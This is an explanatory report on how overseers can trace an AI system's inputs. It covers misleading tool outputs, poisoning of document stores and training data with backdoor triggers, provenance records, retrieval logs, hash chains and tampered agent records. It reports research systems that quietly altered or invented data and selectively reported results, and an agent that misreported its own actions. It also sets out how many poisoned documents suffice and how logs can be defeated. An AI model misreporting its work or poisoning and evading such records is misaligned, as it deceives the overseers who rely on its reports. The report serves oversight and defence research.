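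A separate test used three verifiers, models that check whether the tool output supports an agent's answer. For each case, they judged the same prewritten false answer twice, first with the misleading output and then with the clear one.

| Defect | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: misleading wording | Clear wording | False answers accepted by verifiers: misleading wording | Clear wording |
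|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Identifiers | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers went from accepting the false answers 90 times out of 90 to rejecting them 90 times out of 90. The answers were identical in both conditions, so the change in the tool's wording must have caused the reversal. But the clear versions also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the added facts.

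An answer that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920 seems to agree with an output that begins "Found 20 document(s)", so the verifiers had not been careless. In a control experiment, Jeffries took 46 false answers about scope and completeness that agents had written, and varied the question put to the verifiers and the facts available to them. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted the false answer.

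| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking verifiers whether an answer was correct did not help when they lacked the facts. Giving them the facts helped only partly when they were asked whether the tool output supported the answer, because it still did. A monitor that checks answers against their sources can therefore do its task properly and still approve an answer based on a misdescribed source. Jeffries already knew the missing facts in this control, but an overseer would have to get them from the database or the code.

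Clearer wording did little to stop the agents from confusing identifiers. In these cases, users asked for a scan number, but the tool output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, the agents usually presented it as the scan number, and only 7 of 120 answers correctly stated that the output contained no scan number. Part of the problem may be that the agents tend not to report that requested information is missing, which the other cases did not test in the same way. Jeffries concludes that the software should enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number is required.

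These rates come from a stress test and do not estimate how often such errors occur. Jeffries chose cases from known defects in one system, and the agents had to answer from a single tool result. In live use, they could have searched again, and their standing instructions included warnings about some of these problems.

Other systems lose information in similar ways. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results from the evaluation of a deployed agent and found that the software had truncated 3,827 of them, about a third. The software kept the beginning of each long result and discarded the rest, so a field's position determined whether it was kept. Within the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. If a drug report listed the patient's outcome last, this kind of truncation would remove it.

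Agents may treat partial search results as complete even when the tool's documentation states the limit. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, describes a search tool documented as returning at most five results. When five calendar events came back, agents assumed there were no others and stopped searching.

Formatter defects are fairly easy to find for anyone with access to the code. Jeffries wrote a short prompt asking AI coding agents to compare what each tool does with the output it gives the model. In an old copy of the archive's system that still had both defects, the agents found them and twelve more that Jeffries had not listed. They also found problems in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. One OpenClaw tool reported messages as not found when they were older than the period it had searched, and the project has accepted a fix.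 Jeffries already knew what the archive's defects looked like when writing the prompt, so the OpenClaw result is better evidence that the method works elsewhere.

### Documents planted to mislead

Poisoning a document store means adding false material to it so that a system will retrieve it and give a wrong answer. The attacker needs only a way to add documents, not access to the model. The document store in the invented drug example accepts reports from patients, so almost anyone could submit one. Attackers can also poison training data, which is a separate problem.

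A single planted document can be enough to make a model give an attacker's chosen answer. In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question in three large collections, using systems that retrieved five documents at a time. Qwen3 gave the attacker's answer to 71–80% of questions, and GLM4.5 to 52–71%. Each document was tailored to its question, and only 100 questions were tested per collection, so the results describe targeted attacks, not a general loss of accuracy. The simulated attacker could also read the model's reasoning traces and use them to improve the document, so readable reasoning can help attackers as well as overseers.

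A reviewer could spot a planted document that states the false answer. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead spread the falsehood across several documents, none of which stated the false answer to the user's question. Together they supplied premises from which the model inferred it. Across three models and three sets of questions, the models gave the false answer 80% to 90% of the time when no defence was in place.

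In such a case, the model's deduction can be valid and its citations accurate, so an overseer who checked the logic would find no mistake. Searching the documents for the conclusion would not help either, because none of them states it. The overseer would have to check the premises against an independent source, such as the hospital where a report supposedly originated.

The deduction accounts for only part of the effect. With the false premises alone, success rates were between 28% and 66%. Higher rates depended on extra text that made the planted documents seem authoritative, and a person who opened those documents would probably find the wording odd.

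Zhang and colleagues tried five existing filters that remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. The attack still succeeded between 15% and 79% of the time, depending on the filter and the questions. They also proposed their own defence, HODOR, in which the model answers from each document separately and the majority answer is used. They report that HODOR consistently lowered the attack's success rate, but they show the size of the reduction only in a chart. HODOR also made the model markedly less accurate on honest questions that require facts from more than one document.

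### Whether better reasoning makes models easier to mislead

Zhang and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable because it gets better at connecting the planted premises. On one set of questions, their attack succeeded 46% of the time against Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and 88% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these models differ in size, age and ability to follow instructions, as well as reasoning. Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, which is designed to reason at length, was slightly less vulnerable than Gemini 2.0 Flash on all three sets of questions. Even the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the false answer at least 80% of the time. A model may need some minimum ability to combine documents before the attack can work, but these results don't show that the risk keeps rising beyond that point.

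Song and colleagues made a closer comparison between two Qwen models of the same size, one of which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Four simpler attacks all worked less well on the reasoning model, and the success rate of the most effective one fell from 65% to 32%. The researchers' own tailored attack succeeded 72% of the time against the standard model and 74% against the reasoning model. In this comparison, learning to reason gave some protection against the simpler attacks but made no clear difference to the tailored one. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

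### Attacks in more realistic systems

Many published attacks look less dangerous in systems built like those in commercial use. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three earlier attacks. In a simple system that retrieved whole documents with one search, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. The researchers then added two common features: software that cuts documents into passages, and a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results by how well each passage answers the question. Success fell to between 12% and 37%. Cutting up the planted documents scattered their misleading content, and the reranker tended to push the fragments down the list.

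This protection depends on the attacker not having planned for it. When Nie and colleagues designed an attack for the more realistic system, it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. With any of four published defences added, it still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time. The tested systems answered only about 38% to 58% of the questions correctly even without an attack, so these figures may not apply to a well-built system with a current model.

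Results from one system are a poor guide to another. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) compared 432 combinations of search software, document collection, model and settings. The search software, the collection and the number of documents retrieved mostly determined whether a planted document reached the model. Whether the model then gave the false answer depended more on the model itself and on what else was in the store. The operator of the drug-review system would need to plant harmless test documents in a copy of its own store to learn how exposed it was. This test would show what an attacker could achieve, but not whether anyone had already planted a report.

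## Provenance records for documents and training data

An operator who suspects that someone has planted a report needs to find out where each report in the store came from. A provenance record gives each item's source, the time it was created, every later change, and the person, organisation or program responsible for each step.

Two fields, a hash and a digital signature, make a provenance record harder to falsify. A hash, also called a fingerprint, is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed that exact file.

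### The record for one report

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a report. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or software.

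Because an entity is fixed, an edited report counts as a new entity. The liver-failure report in the invented drug review would therefore have an entry for each version:

| Version | Activity | Agent | Time | Fingerprint | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor writes an account of the liver failure | Doctor A, for the hospital | 3 March, 16:40 | a91f… | The hospital |
| 2 | A clerk adds the severity code "minor" | Clerk B, for the store's operator | 5 March, 09:12 | 7c02… | The operator |
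| 3 | Software cuts out a passage for the search index | Indexing program, for the store's operator | 5 March, 23:00 | e5d8… | The operator |

In the notation that W3C uses for its examples, the clerk's step looks like this:

```
activity(coding, 2026-03-05T09:10:00, 2026-03-05T09:12:00)
used(coding, report-v1)
wasGeneratedBy(report-v2, coding)
wasDerivedFrom(report-v2, report-v1)
wasAssociatedWith(coding, clerk-B)
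actedOnBehalfOf(clerk-B, operator)
```

The first line gives the start and end of the coding. The next three record that the coding used version 1 and produced version 2, and that version 2 derives from version 1. The last two identify the clerk and the clerk's employer. Fingerprints and signatures would be extra attributes, which the standard lets each application define.

If the word "minor" looks odd to the safety officer, this record shows that the code first appeared in version 2 and who entered it. The officer needs copies of both versions to see what changed, because fingerprints show only that the versions differ, as they are supposed to.

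The clerk who entered the wrong code may also write the provenance record. W3C addresses this by treating a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own author and date, so that an overseer can check who vouches for the history. This does not help if one person holds the signing key and can edit both the report and its history.

The standard leaves it to whoever writes the record to judge whether a product derives from something that an activity used. A painter, for example, may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a list of the 40 reports that an AI system read does not show which of them affected its conclusion.

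### Where a value came from and why a result includes it

Databases allow a more exact account of provenance, because a query combines records by fixed rules. Buneman, Khanna and Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance in *Why and Where* (2001), and Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan explain the distinction in *Provenance in Databases* (2009). Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. Why-provenance identifies each set of records that is enough on its own to put a row in the result.

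In one example, a travel site has a table of agencies with phone numbers and a table of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. One agency in the result is HarborCruz. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the table of agencies. The why-provenance of its whole row is a pair of records, the agency's entry and its boat tour. Another agency, BayTours, offers two boat tours, so two different pairs each justify its place in the result.

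Suppose the safety officer asks a database for every hospital that has reported a serious liver reaction. Where-provenance would trace a severity code in the result to the cell the clerk filled in. Why-provenance would show whether a hospital would stay on the list if one of its reports turned out to be false. Neither would help with the miscoded report, because a hospital whose only report is coded "minor" has no row in the result to trace.

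Provenance also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows, but one copies the agency's name from the first table and the other copies it from the second, so the name's where-provenance differs. Language models are harder to trace because they don't combine records by readable rules. A citation in a model's answer looks like where-provenance, but the model may have written the sentence from memory and added the citation afterwards.

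### Signed credentials for files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a widely used standard for attaching signed provenance records to images, video, audio and documents such as PDFs. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

The camera or editing program makes a set of statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. They can cover the device, the date, the edits and any earlier files used to make it. One assertion contains a fingerprint of the file's content. The program then lists the fingerprints of all the assertions in a short document called a claim, which it signs. If someone later changes the content or any assertion, the fingerprints will no longer match.

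The signature usually belongs to the company that makes the hardware or software, not to the photographer or writer. Verification software compares the signer's certificate with a list of trusted signers. A valid credential on a hospital's PDF report might show that a particular records system exported the file on 3 March, but not which doctor wrote it.

Credentials are easy to lose. Many websites discard attached data from uploaded files, and a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't carry the original's credentials. The result looks just like a file that never had credentials, so their absence is not evidence of tampering. The standard allows for an invisible watermark that software can use to look up a stored copy of the credentials, but this works only if someone kept the copy and the watermark is still detectable.

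An attacker can therefore submit a file without a credential instead of forging one. The store's operator could block this by rejecting every report that lacks credentials, but most honest patients would then be unable to contribute.

A retrieval system routinely puts only the text of the PDF report into the model's context and leaves the credentials in the file. The operator therefore has to check the credentials when the report arrives and store the result with each passage. Having software act on that result would be better than passing it to the model as a label, because reliability labels had little effect on the models in the search experiment.

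### Genuine sources of false statements

A valid signature confirms who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. If a doctor wrongly blames a patient's liver failure on alcohol and the hospital signs the report, the signature will be valid until someone corrects the report. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a forged laboratory result.

In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer warn that encrypting corrupted data "just locks in errors". One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data caused an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A signature on those readings would have confirmed that they came from the sensor, but not that they were accurate.

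The essay recommends three protections for data that enters a system: authenticating the source, signing sensor readings, and checking several channels against one another. Only the cross-check can catch an honest mistake, and only if the channels are independent. Suppose three doctors each misjudge the cause of a liver failure 10% of the time. If they examine the patient separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If two of them copy the third's opinion, all three will be wrong in one case in 10, even if the hospital signs all three reports.

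A complete provenance record would reveal the copying, because all three reports would trace back to the same original. But people who copy a statement seldom record that they did. Once someone retypes or paraphrases it, the text has a new fingerprint and a new author, so the record appears to show a new source. Duplication can also make a danger look greater than it is. If the hospital, the patient and the manufacturer each file a report on the same liver failure, the store will seem to contain three cases.

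Scoring sources by reputation may add to the problem, because a false claim that many authors have repeated could have a high citation count. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide to safeguards, lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals for rating a document, alongside fingerprints and signatures for checking its authenticity.

### What developers disclose about training data

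The overseer has to rely on the developer's disclosures to trace knowledge that a model absorbed in training. One established format for these is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. A dataset's creators answer standard questions about its purpose, its contents, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, without an entry for each document, and its accuracy depends on how much the creators know about their own data.

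The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name large public datasets and describe private and synthetic data in general terms. They also list the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. An overseer could learn from such a summary that a model trained on a certain medical website, but not which pages the developer used, when it copied them or whether they were accurate.

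OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. This is possible because the institute publishes the complete data. A match shows that the model had the chance to learn a phrase from a document, but not that the document caused the answer. A model can also learn a claim from documents that express it in other words, which word-for-word matching would miss.

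A developer could also publish a false list of training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a verifier the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier can rerun short stretches of the training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. The verifier can also test a saved copy on the batch it was supposedly just trained on. A model does unusually well for a time on text it has just seen, so if the copy does no better on that batch than on other text, the developer probably did not train on that batch.

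Small secret additions are harder to catch than false claims about the listed data, because every listed document would still pass the memory test. Rerunning training could reveal an addition, but only if its effect were larger than the small differences normal between runs on different hardware. The verifier would also need to see all the data, which developers are reluctant to allow. Even a perfect proof would show only which documents a developer used, not whether any were harmful.

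### How few documents it takes to poison a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few malicious documents have an effect when mixed with billions of ordinary ones in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

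The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. There, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

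*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out two limits to this result. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

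Later studies mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs, although no attack worked with fewer than 750 examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small fine-tuning study, the larger of two models needed fewer poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining can survive later training on clean data, and argues that developers should treat the origin of training data as a security matter.

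*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's ability to predict clean text declines as the share of corrupted data grows, following an approximate power law. A developer who checks only for a general decline in quality could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on a few hundred documents.

An attacker may be able to get documents into a training set without controlling any website. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's page would reach the final data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success.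 At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is plausible with automated posting.

That estimate may understate the attacker's effort, since the researchers posted nothing on real sites and could not account for hidden defences against spam. But the study does identify a weakness in recording provenance by domain. In the EU's summary, a comment planted below a news article would appear under the news site's name.

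Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that gap to under 3 points, and in their smallest model it reduced the gap from 19 points to 7. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of this general bias, especially in larger models. This result is weak evidence about backdoors, because ordinary training examples rarely trigger them.

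### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

A reader would notice something wrong with the gibberish documents, but not with the training data used in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often gave the teacher's. The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model.

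Researchers disagree about whether this is a serious risk. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when the whole model was fine-tuned. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones in its training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions.

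*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports less clear-cut results. One of its models picked up a trait from number lists under full fine-tuning, although the trait faded in most of those runs as training continued. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results. The effect appears fragile, but the evidence doesn't rule it out in practice.

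Screening can also fail when the text has meaning. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues also found that harmful data can seem harmless in a test and become harmful once a developer mixes it with clean data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

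The same pattern appeared in three other experiments. The first used outdated bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. The second used examples of cheating on tests, with an instruction that asked for the cheating. The third used a small image classifier and pictures of digits, some of which had a white patch and a wrong label. In each experiment, the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger.

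| Behaviour measured when the trigger was present | Poisoned data only | Poisoned and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Answers in a 19th-century style | 8% | 72% |
| Misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Digits misread as a 7 | 10% | 61% |

The language results in the table come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its misalignment rate was 4% before fine-tuning, so the poisoned data alone barely changed it. Every training set in that experiment contained 970 examples, so the mixture that produced 16% had only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the set that produced 7%. Longer training does not explain the German result either, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

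The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both a number list and the name Michael, so either could explain the German influence. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the model, which is the number-list task. The trait then appears with number lists but not in ordinary conversation. Clean lists rule out the task as the explanation, leaving only the name.

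They express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data that matches it. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, and c is much the larger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% when there is no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, it stays at 3%.

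The experiments broadly fit this formula. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student stopped answering in German. Removing the names from the training data had the same effect. But the formula does not explain why one model learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language experiments also covered only fine-tuning of two small models on data the researchers constructed, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

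A test of one suspicious dataset may not predict what the dataset will do in the full mixture. If an auditor had trained a trial model on only the 5,000 lists, the lists would have seemed safe. Testing a model trained on everything would be more informative, but the auditor would see the behaviour only if a prompt included the word "Michael".

If the provenance record for each list included the instructions given to the model that wrote it, a reviewer could find the order to answer in German, which reading the lists could not reveal. But the record should probably stay outside the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising tags and templates that identify a source before mixing data, since a feature found only in the poisoned examples can become the trigger. They have not yet tested whether this works.

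## Logs of searches, retrieved documents and tool results

A provenance record can show that a hospital wrote the liver-failure report and that a clerk coded it as "minor", but not whether a particular search returned the report or how much of its text reached the model. To find that out, the safety officer needs a retrieval log, which records each query, its results and the exact text passed to the model. The officer needs the same kind of log for the results of any other tools an agent uses, such as a calculator or a database.

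### What a retrieval log should contain

The officer should be able to replay a search from the log by running the same query on the same data and getting the same results. In the invented drug review, one entry might look like this:

```
entry:            212
time:             2026-03-09 14:02:07
written by:       search service
query:            "common side effects"
store version:    8 March 2026, fingerprint c47a…
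search software:  index 14, ranking model 3.2
filters:          none
reports scored:   2,000
cutoff:           best 40
results:          rank  1  report 0731, version 2, score 0.842
                  ...
                  rank 40  report 1650, version 2, score 0.613
just missed:      rank 41  report 1187, version 2, score 0.612
text to model:    40 passages, saved copy, fingerprint 90d3…
shortened:        report 0412 (rank 12), 6,200 characters cut to 2,000
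previous entry:   fingerprint 5be1…
this entry:       fingerprint d20f…
```

Report 1187 is the liver-failure report, whose score missed the cutoff by 0.001. A log of only the 40 results would not show this. The entry also gives the officer a reason to doubt the query, since "common side effects" is a poor way to search for a rare, serious one.

The store version matters because the same query could return different results if the operator adds or corrects reports next week. A new ranking model could also change the order. Recording the total and the cutoff guards against the mistake agents made with the Pilsudski Institute's archive, where they mistook the first 20 of 4,772 documents for the whole set. The officer can see from the "shortened" line that part of report 0412 never reached the model.

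The log therefore separates what the model could have retrieved (2,000 reports) from what entered its context (40 passages, one of them incomplete). *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) recommends recording what entered the context. Its sample entry gives the query, the identifiers of three retrieved passages and the total length of the text. That is the right record for working out what could have influenced a conclusion. An overseer looking for cherry-picking also needs to know what else the model could have retrieved, but the sample has no store version, scores or total count, so the overseer could not find out what ranked fourth.

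The officer can also use the saved text to rerun the reasoning. In what Vispute and Kadam call mock replay, software runs the recorded tool results through a different model or prompt and compares the new conclusions with the old ones. Because the inputs stay the same, this tests only the reasoning. A live replay repeats the steps on current systems, so its results may differ because the data has changed.

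Many agents also save notes to a memory that they can read in later sessions. For example, if the model writes "No serious liver harm found" after this search, it could rely on that note a month later without searching again. Whenever the agent adds, changes or deletes a note, the log needs a new entry that records the old text, the new text and which earlier entry the note came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. The paper surveys 435 works and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving such material than on controlling or correcting it.

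### Why the agent should not write its own log

A model that keeps its own log can make mistakes in the log as well as in its answer. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Their proposed Agent Execution Record compares two layers of evidence. In the first layer, the agent records each step: why it took the step, which tool it called, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. In the second, three programs record the agent's actions without its cooperation:

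- A proxy in front of each tool server logs every request and response.
- A trap in the command line logs every command before it runs.
- A file watcher logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but cannot change them. After the run, another program tries to match each intercepted call to a step in the agent's account with the same tool and inputs. Calls without a matching step are hidden actions, and steps without a matching call are fabricated. The program turns the comparison into a score between 0 and 1.

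The comparison Vispute and Kadam describe covers the tools an agent used and the inputs it gave them, but not the text the tools returned, although the proxy records it. An overseer of input data would need to check that text too, because an agent can report the right query and misquote the result. The agent's stated reasons also remain unverified. The paper gives no detection rates, and its evaluation was still under way.

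*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research assistant with a similar division. The agent writes a lab notebook of hypotheses, decisions and observations. The application separately logs every action, with a fingerprint of the files that the action read or wrote, and the agent has no tool that can write to this log. If a notebook entry cites a chart and the chart's file later changes, the application marks the citation as out of date. It also labels each link between an action and a file as "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring action could have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement.

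### How a hash chain exposes a deleted entry

The developers of K-Dense BYOK describe their notebook as hash-chained. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that nobody can quietly remove one from the middle. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, calculates the fingerprint of each entry from three things:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, content of entry *n*)

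Four entries from the drug review would be linked like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | The officer's question | 18e0… | 5be1… |
| 212 | Search for "common side effects" | 5be1… | d20f… |
| 213 | Note saved to memory | d20f… | 77ac… |
| 214 | Final answer | 77ac… | b316… |

Suppose someone deletes entry 212 to hide the near miss. The numbering jumps from 211 to 213, and entry 213 refers to a fingerprint, d20f…, that no remaining entry has. If the culprit renumbers entry 213 and points it at 5be1…, the entry no longer matches its own fingerprint, and recalculating that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 214. To hide the deletion, the culprit has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which changes the final one, b316….

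Anyone who controls the whole log can do this in moments, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final fingerprint would notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that work on genomes, describes a simpler attack, which is to delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. An outside party should therefore keep a record of the number of entries as well as the latest fingerprint.

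Calculating the fingerprints with a secret key adds some protection, because someone who can edit the log but lacks the key cannot produce valid fingerprints. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain of ten entries, and the software detected a deleted middle entry in all 100 trials. It also detected every edit, reordering and forged fingerprint. These results confirm that the software worked as designed, but the simulated attacker never had the key.

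### Records that are false from the start

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the entry is already false at that point. The study modified a coding agent's harness, the ordinary software that calls tools for the model and records the run. In 14 runs, the harness left one of the model's replies out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain integrity check.

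In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record. This already causes unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records were missing replies for this or one other reason, but each still looked complete.

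Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers to identify the altered records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

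A second record worked much better. A proxy outside the harness logged every message to and from the model, and another process logged every program that ran and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records, treating anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an addition or alteration. Using rules fixed before the runs, the software found 64 of 66 planted changes and did not wrongly flag any of 84 unaltered records as containing invented material.

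On another set of records, the same method found 109 of 115 changes, but its false alarms are harder to judge. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the team had named in advance, and only one after the team added more. All of these tests used coding tasks of seven minutes or less.

In a further test, the harness changed a failing software test result to a passing one before logging it or sending it to the model, so the log of the model's messages also contained the false result. The other outside log recorded the program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An exit code would not reveal a changed sentence in a medical report. In the drug review, the search service could log the text it sends and the proxy could log the text the model receives, so that the officer could compare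 the two.

An intact log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. If the server's log is complete, the firm's statement is false. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so an auditor can't determine whether a person approved it, even if the surviving entries verify.

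Zhao and colleagues recommend that an organisation specify the policy, the scope, the records needed and who writes them before anyone checks a claim. If the operator of the drug review claims that every search covers all 2,000 reports, the evidence should be the search service's log and an independent count of the reports in the store, not just the agent's statement that it searched everything.

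### Finding errors with and without logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs help an auditor. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

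The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both sometimes changed their data without disclosing it. In one experiment, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. In those four runs and one other, it had used a small sample of the data or made up its own, and the final papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

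The systems also reported results selectively. Each one scores its finished experiments and picks the best to develop or report, so a reader of the final paper would see only the chosen experiment. The researchers gave this selection step five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This should not have changed the selection, because test data is for a single final check. But Agent Laboratory chose the experiment ranked top on training and validation data in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, and The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

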